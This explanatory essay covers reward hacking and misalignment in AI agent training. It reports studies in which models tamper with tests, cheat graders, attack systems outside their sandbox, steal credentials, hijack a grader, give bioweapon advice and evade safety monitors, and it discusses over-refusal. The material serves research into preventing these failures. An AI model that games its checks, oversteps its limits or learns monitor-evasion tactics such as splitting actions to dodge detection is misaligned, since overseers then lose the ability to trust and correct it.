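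To cover unclear authority, a developer needs pairs of tasks. In one, the daughter asks for her mother's refund and the order lists her as a contact who may receive it. In the other, the order doesn't mention her. An agent that always pays or always asks gets half of these tasks right, so it has to read the order to do better. The developer could also vary who gives an instruction and when, for example by having Lee halt all refunds midway through an attempt. Mythos 5 forgot scope reminders within three turns, which suggests that some instructions should come early and still apply much later.

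A grader that scores side effects misses any harm that isn't on its list, and it could also be misled by an agent's excuses for its actions. A similar problem affected one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could see that reasoning, which described everything as simulated.

### When an agent refuses too much

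An agent that refuses everything would score as perfectly safe on some of these measures. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained only on harmful prompts refused 32–36% of plain harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks reduced this to 14–17%, but the success rate of real attacks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a similar precaution for agents, combining 50,000 harmless tool-use traces with 28,705 safety traces.

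Safety and usefulness don't always conflict. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's own failures into training examples. Harmful compliance on fraud tasks fell from 75% to 14%. In a separate banking test, attacks still succeeded 59% of the time, down from 88%. The agent also completed 34% of its tasks in that test, up from 9%, so it hadn't become safer by refusing to work.

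Some agents lack a proper way to refuse tasks. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in one benchmark when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. They refused more than 90% when given a refusal tool and a step for thinking about safety, with no extra training. GPT-4o's average harm score on the tasks it still accepted rose from 0.31 to 0.67, probably because the few tasks left were those it hadn't recognised as harmful, so it completed them.

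Usability complaints are worth investigating before a developer acts on them. Employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 trained without the alignment environments, but that version's training also penalised unnecessary questions. They may have preferred it mainly because it asked fewer questions, in which case Anthropic could have kept the environments and most of the convenience.

The shop would have to count needless referrals as well as wrong payments. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 refund requests are doubtful, and the agent refers all 10 to Lee along with 5% of the rest. Lee would get about 60 cases, about 50 of them ordinary, and might soon start approving them without reading them.

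## Environments that reward cheating

The shop's agent couldn't make the refund because the customer had closed her card. Refunding an older order instead earned full marks, because the grader checked only that she received $64. If training reinforces that trick, the agent may use it with other customers. It may also learn a broader habit, such as working out what the grader checks and doing only that, which would affect tasks unrelated to refunds. Since late 2025, several teams have tested how far such habits spread, and their results vary widely between models.

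### From a chance exploit to a habit

An agent has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it. Suppose it uses the older-order trick in a share q of its attempts, and the trick scores R₁ on average while honest attempts score R₀. In the simplest policy-gradient training, each update shifts the log-odds of using the trick, log(q/(1 − q)), by an amount proportional to

q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀)

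The factor q(1 − q) is about 0.001 when the agent uses the trick in 0.1% of attempts, 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. A rare trick therefore spreads slowly at first and much faster once it is common. GRPO shortens the slow phase because it gives a lone success among failures a large advantage. Large runs also give the agent more chances to use the trick. At a rate of one use per 1,000 attempts, a run with eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks that allow the trick will contain about eight uses.

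If an agent refunds the wrong order but passes because the check looks only at the total, training reinforces everything the agent wrote in that attempt. This includes the refund call and perhaps some reasoning about what the check misses. The call is useful only for refunds, but the reasoning could also earn points when the agent edits a spreadsheet or fixes failing tests. If it does, the agent may start trying to work out what the grader will check in every task.

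Researchers call that last habit reward seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. In a well-known early case, an agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that considers faking a test result and decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Such a model behaves as intended, but perhaps only while it expects someone to check.

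Current agents often cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that write the expected answers into their code, tamper with the tests and reason openly about fooling the grader, sometimes while citing an instruction not to cheat.

### When cheating at code leads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat at programming can make a model misbehave in other situations. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe both experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

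MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught the model how to cheat, either by describing the exploits in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to three kinds of exploit. Models that learned to cheat there also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including tests of whether they would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Training on the documents alone had no such effect, so the practice at cheating seems to have mattered.

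Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the cheating, for instance by penalising it with an accurate detector. The second was to use a wider range of situations in the safety training based on human feedback. The third was to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, a method called inoculation prompting.

Without access to Anthropic's models or environments, Golechha and colleagues built the same kinds of exploit into public programming-contest problems, dropping those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on the first try. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models instead learned about the exploits from about 70,000 invented documents,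 only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

The table gives results for some of the more misaligned models. The average covers six evaluations.

| Model | Source of its knowledge | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
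| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

Most of the effect comes from one of the six evaluations. In the worst run, the evaluation for framing a colleague accounts for 65 of the roughly 77 percentage points summed across all six, so the model's bad behavior is far from general.

As a baseline, Golechha and colleagues also trained models the same way with the exploits switched off. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than this baseline after learning to cheat from documents. The result is less clear for the most misaligned run, which used Olmo 7B, because its baseline had also become more misaligned. Unlike in Anthropic's experiments, the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned in some further runs,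 which accidentally combined documents and prompts.

The results may be uneven because some models cheat without thinking about it. Trainers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a higher penalty, Olmo 32B more often reasoned its way towards an honest solution and then submitted a cheat. Golechha and colleagues suspect that such a model has memorised the trick, which would make the cheating less likely to generalise to other behaviour. It would also be harder to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

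### Models that hardly learned to cheat

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI had trouble getting models to cheat at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a weak grader and a secure one, and the difference between their scores measures cheating. The problem descriptions contain hints that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

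The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one typical run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that rise came from honest but buggy answers that passed weak tests. The models learned to cheat at a useful rate only when the prompt asked them to look for exploits, a setup the researchers considered too unlike ordinary training.

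They then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen had evidently learned how to cheat without becoming much more likely to do so unprompted.

Qwen models can also learn to cheat when trained on flawed environments. In a separate experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-4B programming problems in which it could replace the grader's test with its own, but didn't tell it about this loophole. Before training, it replaced the test, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts. Within about 100 updates, it was cheating in every run, and it ended up cheating on 79% of test problems.

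The difference may come from the loopholes. The 4-billion-parameter model faced the same easy loophole in every problem, so each success reinforced the same trick. EleutherAI's problems had 26 kinds of loopholes, some of them hard to find, and a small model may have used each kind too rarely for training to reinforce it.

### Eighty environments with known flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable, all taken from the company's real training. They named the model Hacker-Opus.

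Hacker-Opus cheated during training, and in simulated security exercises it did far worse things to get a high score. In one, it was given internet access but told that everything outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, moved through a computing cluster and tried to take over the grader to obtain an answer key. In a third, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered planting a malicious dataset but stopped on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared real and attacked it anyway.

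The model also misbehaved outside security work. It gave advice on building biological weapons when it thought this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its reasoning expressed a strong wish to please the grader. The starting checkpoint, from before the cheating, never carried out an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or where misconduct wouldn't have earned a high score. The researchers found no sign that its goals included preserving itself, sabotaging research or gaining reward beyond the current task. A developer who ran only the usual alignment tests would therefore have had great difficulty spotting the problem.

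The flaws were real and came from environments that Anthropic had built to train its models. The company thinks the experiment plausibly shows what might have happened if it hadn't worked to prevent and detect cheating. But it chose the 80 environments because they were flawed, and an ordinary run mixes such environments with sound ones. Suppose that looking for an exploit first gains 1 point in the 5% of environments that have one, and wastes effort worth 0.1 points in the others. The average effect is 0.05 − 0.095, or −0.045 points, so training on the mix would discourage the habit, whereas in the 80 flawed environments it gains a full point every time.

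So the experiment can't show how many flawed environments are too many. The arithmetic also holds only if the agent looks for exploits everywhere. An agent that can recognise a flawed environment gains from exploiting it without wasting effort looking for exploits in sound ones, so for such an agent even 5% flawed environments might be too many.

The extra training evidently caused Hacker-Opus's attacks, but comparing the model with its starting checkpoint does not show whether the cause was the environments that reward cheating or the large amount of extra reinforcement learning. Training a copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the two effects. Golechha and colleagues ran this control with their open models, and their baseline drifted, which suggests that the control is worth running here too. Anthropic concludes only that cheating in training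 is a plausible contributor to the unauthorised attacks of 2026.

### Measuring the wish to please a grader

Hacker-Opus often mentioned the grader in its reasoning, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models believed and watched what they did. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used two interchangeable ways of writing a loop in the programming language Python, list comprehensions and for-loops:

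1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that describe the reverse.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

If G is the style the documents attribute to the grader and D the style they attribute to the developer, then

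grader gap = rate(G = comprehensions, D = for-loops) − rate(G = for-loops, D = comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap. Setting two authorities against each other is the clever part. If the documents mentioned only the grader's taste, a model might write more comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or simply because the documents kept bringing them up.

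Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as users and an invented EU regulation, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. The model was therefore becoming more responsive to graders, not to authority in general.

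They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The early version behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty or completion. A good score on an honesty test may therefore reflect the model's beliefs about the test.

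To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used a GPT-OSS 120B model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because even the unmodified model had a large gap, it is better to compare versions of one model than to read much into a single figure. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not become as inclined to cheat.

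The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the test on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The effect may require a longer training run or a more capable model, or it may depend on which environments a developer uses.

Some models may pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking, and that their risks differ. The o3 test wouldn't necessarily detect them.

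### Why more variety can favour pleasing the grader

Training in many environments seems to help agents. The smallest Agent World Model agent, for example, improved only with such training. Recent theory suggests that the same variety can also favour reward seeking.

Suppose a training run includes 100,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 10,000 times if there are ten environments, but only up to 100 times if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards and supplying it, can be reinforced up to 100,000 times in either case. Greater variety therefore weakens the local tricks but not the general strategy.

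*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a toy mathematical model. Reasoning about reward can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end of training, provided the training is varied enough. The less likely it is at the start, the more varied the training must be. The boundary between cases where it ends up dominating and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

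Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking.

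The argument depends on behaviour reinforced in one environment carrying over to others, and it applies equally to good habits. Reading the rules first and checking the result afterwards also work in most environments, and instilling such habits is much of what the developer hopes to gain from variety. In a sound environment, an agent that aims to do the job behaves the same as one that aims to please the grader, so training favours neither. Training in flawed environments favours the agent that aims to please the grader.

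It makes more sense to keep a wide variety of environments and add some that reward honest behavior over cheating than to return to a handful, which would produce an agent that fails in unfamiliar offices. Anthropic's alignment environments, for example, reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible.

Even alignment environments may teach the wrong lesson. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the possibility that a reward seeker would learn only that this grader rewards good behaviour, which might not carry over to situations without a clear grader. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a similar point about agents that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks and learn to respect safety rules only in the former. A developer could use the o3 test to check this by training two copies of a model,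 one with alignment environments and one without, and seeing whether the first depends less on its beliefs about the grader or has only changed those beliefs.

### Repairing environments and reading transcripts

Repairing a flaw removes the reward that teaches an agent to exploit it. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, models trained on the same problems without the loophole cheated on about 0% of test problems, compared with 79% for those trained with it. But developers can only repair flaws they know about, and tests that stop today's model from cheating may not stop the next one, as Rajan's experiment with two generations of Claude showed.

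Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove flawed environments. The biased reasoning found in the 2026 incidents has become less common in its newer models. Anthropic suspects that its updated environments, including the alignment environments it added, are responsible. Because its released models reflect both the repairs and the added alignment environments, they don't show how much the repairs contributed.

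Developers find many flaws in training environments by reading what agents did during training. According to a study cited by MIRI, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A reviewer who searched for admissions of cheating would miss many of these episodes, as well as the 28% that included no explicit rationale.

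Developers can review very large numbers of transcripts if the behavior leaves a sign that is easy to search for. In Anthropic's search for unintended internet access, software first selected 9.2 million transcripts by features such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including one of the serious incidents. Cheating on a grader often leaves no such sign. For example, to detect a refund on the wrong order, a reviewer has to compare the refund with the complaint.

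### Penalties that teach concealment

A developer who finds cheating in a transcript may be tempted to give that attempt a bad score. Suppose the older-order trick scores 1 if a monitor misses it and −c if the monitor catches it, while an honest attempt scores 0. If the monitor catches a share d of cases, the trick pays on average whenever

(1 − d) − dc > 0, or d < 1/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 3, the monitor has to catch at least a quarter of cases to make the trick unprofitable. The share it catches, d, is an average over many ways of doing the trick. If the monitor catches 60% of refunds on old orders but only 5% of refunds split between two orders, the agent gains most by splitting refunds. As the agent learns to do this, d falls.

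Baum argues that, because of such incentives, more training can make a monitored agent less safe, and better monitors only prolong the contest between agent and monitor. The same incentives can favour biased reasoning even if no one scores it, because an agent that persuades itself to break a rule gets the reward for breaking it.

Penalties worked better in experiments than the theory suggests, at least in short runs. With a perfect detector, penalising every cheat kept Qwen3-4B's cheating at about zero. Discarding the cheats from training worked nearly as well, at 0.9%. Penalties also kept cheating at zero with a detector that used the model's internal activity and was right only about 80% of the time. Less accurate detectors gave worse results, because penalties on honest work lowered the model's coding ability, and in some runs the model learned to exploit the detector's mistakes. The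 runs lasted 200 updates, which gives a 4-billion-parameter model little time to find a way round the penalties.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose adding a small set of extra weights to the model instead of penalizing cheating. When a monitor flags an attempt to cheat, training can change only those weights, and the researchers delete them at the end. The monitor doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. Deleting the weights can also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, probably because they have something in common with the kinds it caught.

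*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) covers reinforcement learning on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on a stronger model's traces, some of which contained cheating, without teaching it to cheat. This could be useful to a developer who buys traces and doesn't trust all of them. The monitors were simple, and nobody knows whether a much larger model's cheating would stay in the removable weights.

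### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit what a model learns from cheating that gets through during training. For example, the shop might tell its agent during training that any refund that gets the customer her $64 is fine in this test shop. The agent can then use the older-order trick without disobeying anyone, so training is less likely to strengthen a general disregard for instructions. In real use, the shop removes this permission, and the agent should go back to following the rules.

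MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to stop cheating from spreading to other misconduct. A harder test is whether the model stops cheating once it no longer has permission. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* compares inoculation with a rival method, spillway design, which first fine-tunes the model on examples that display a chosen motive for cheating. The hope is that later training will strengthen that motive rather than a worse one.

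| Method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prompt that allows cheating in general | About 50% |
| Prompt that also explains how to cheat | About 0% |
| Spillway design | About 10% |
| Spillway design without the initial fine-tuning | About 100% |

The Qwen3-4B researchers also found that inoculation gave only modest protection, with results that varied a good deal between runs.

A developer can write the specific prompt only if they already know the exploit, and then it is usually better to repair the environment. The shop's grader, for example, could check which order the $64 went to. Inoculation makes more sense for flaws nobody has found yet, but for those the developer can use only the general prompt, which left the model cheating about half the time.
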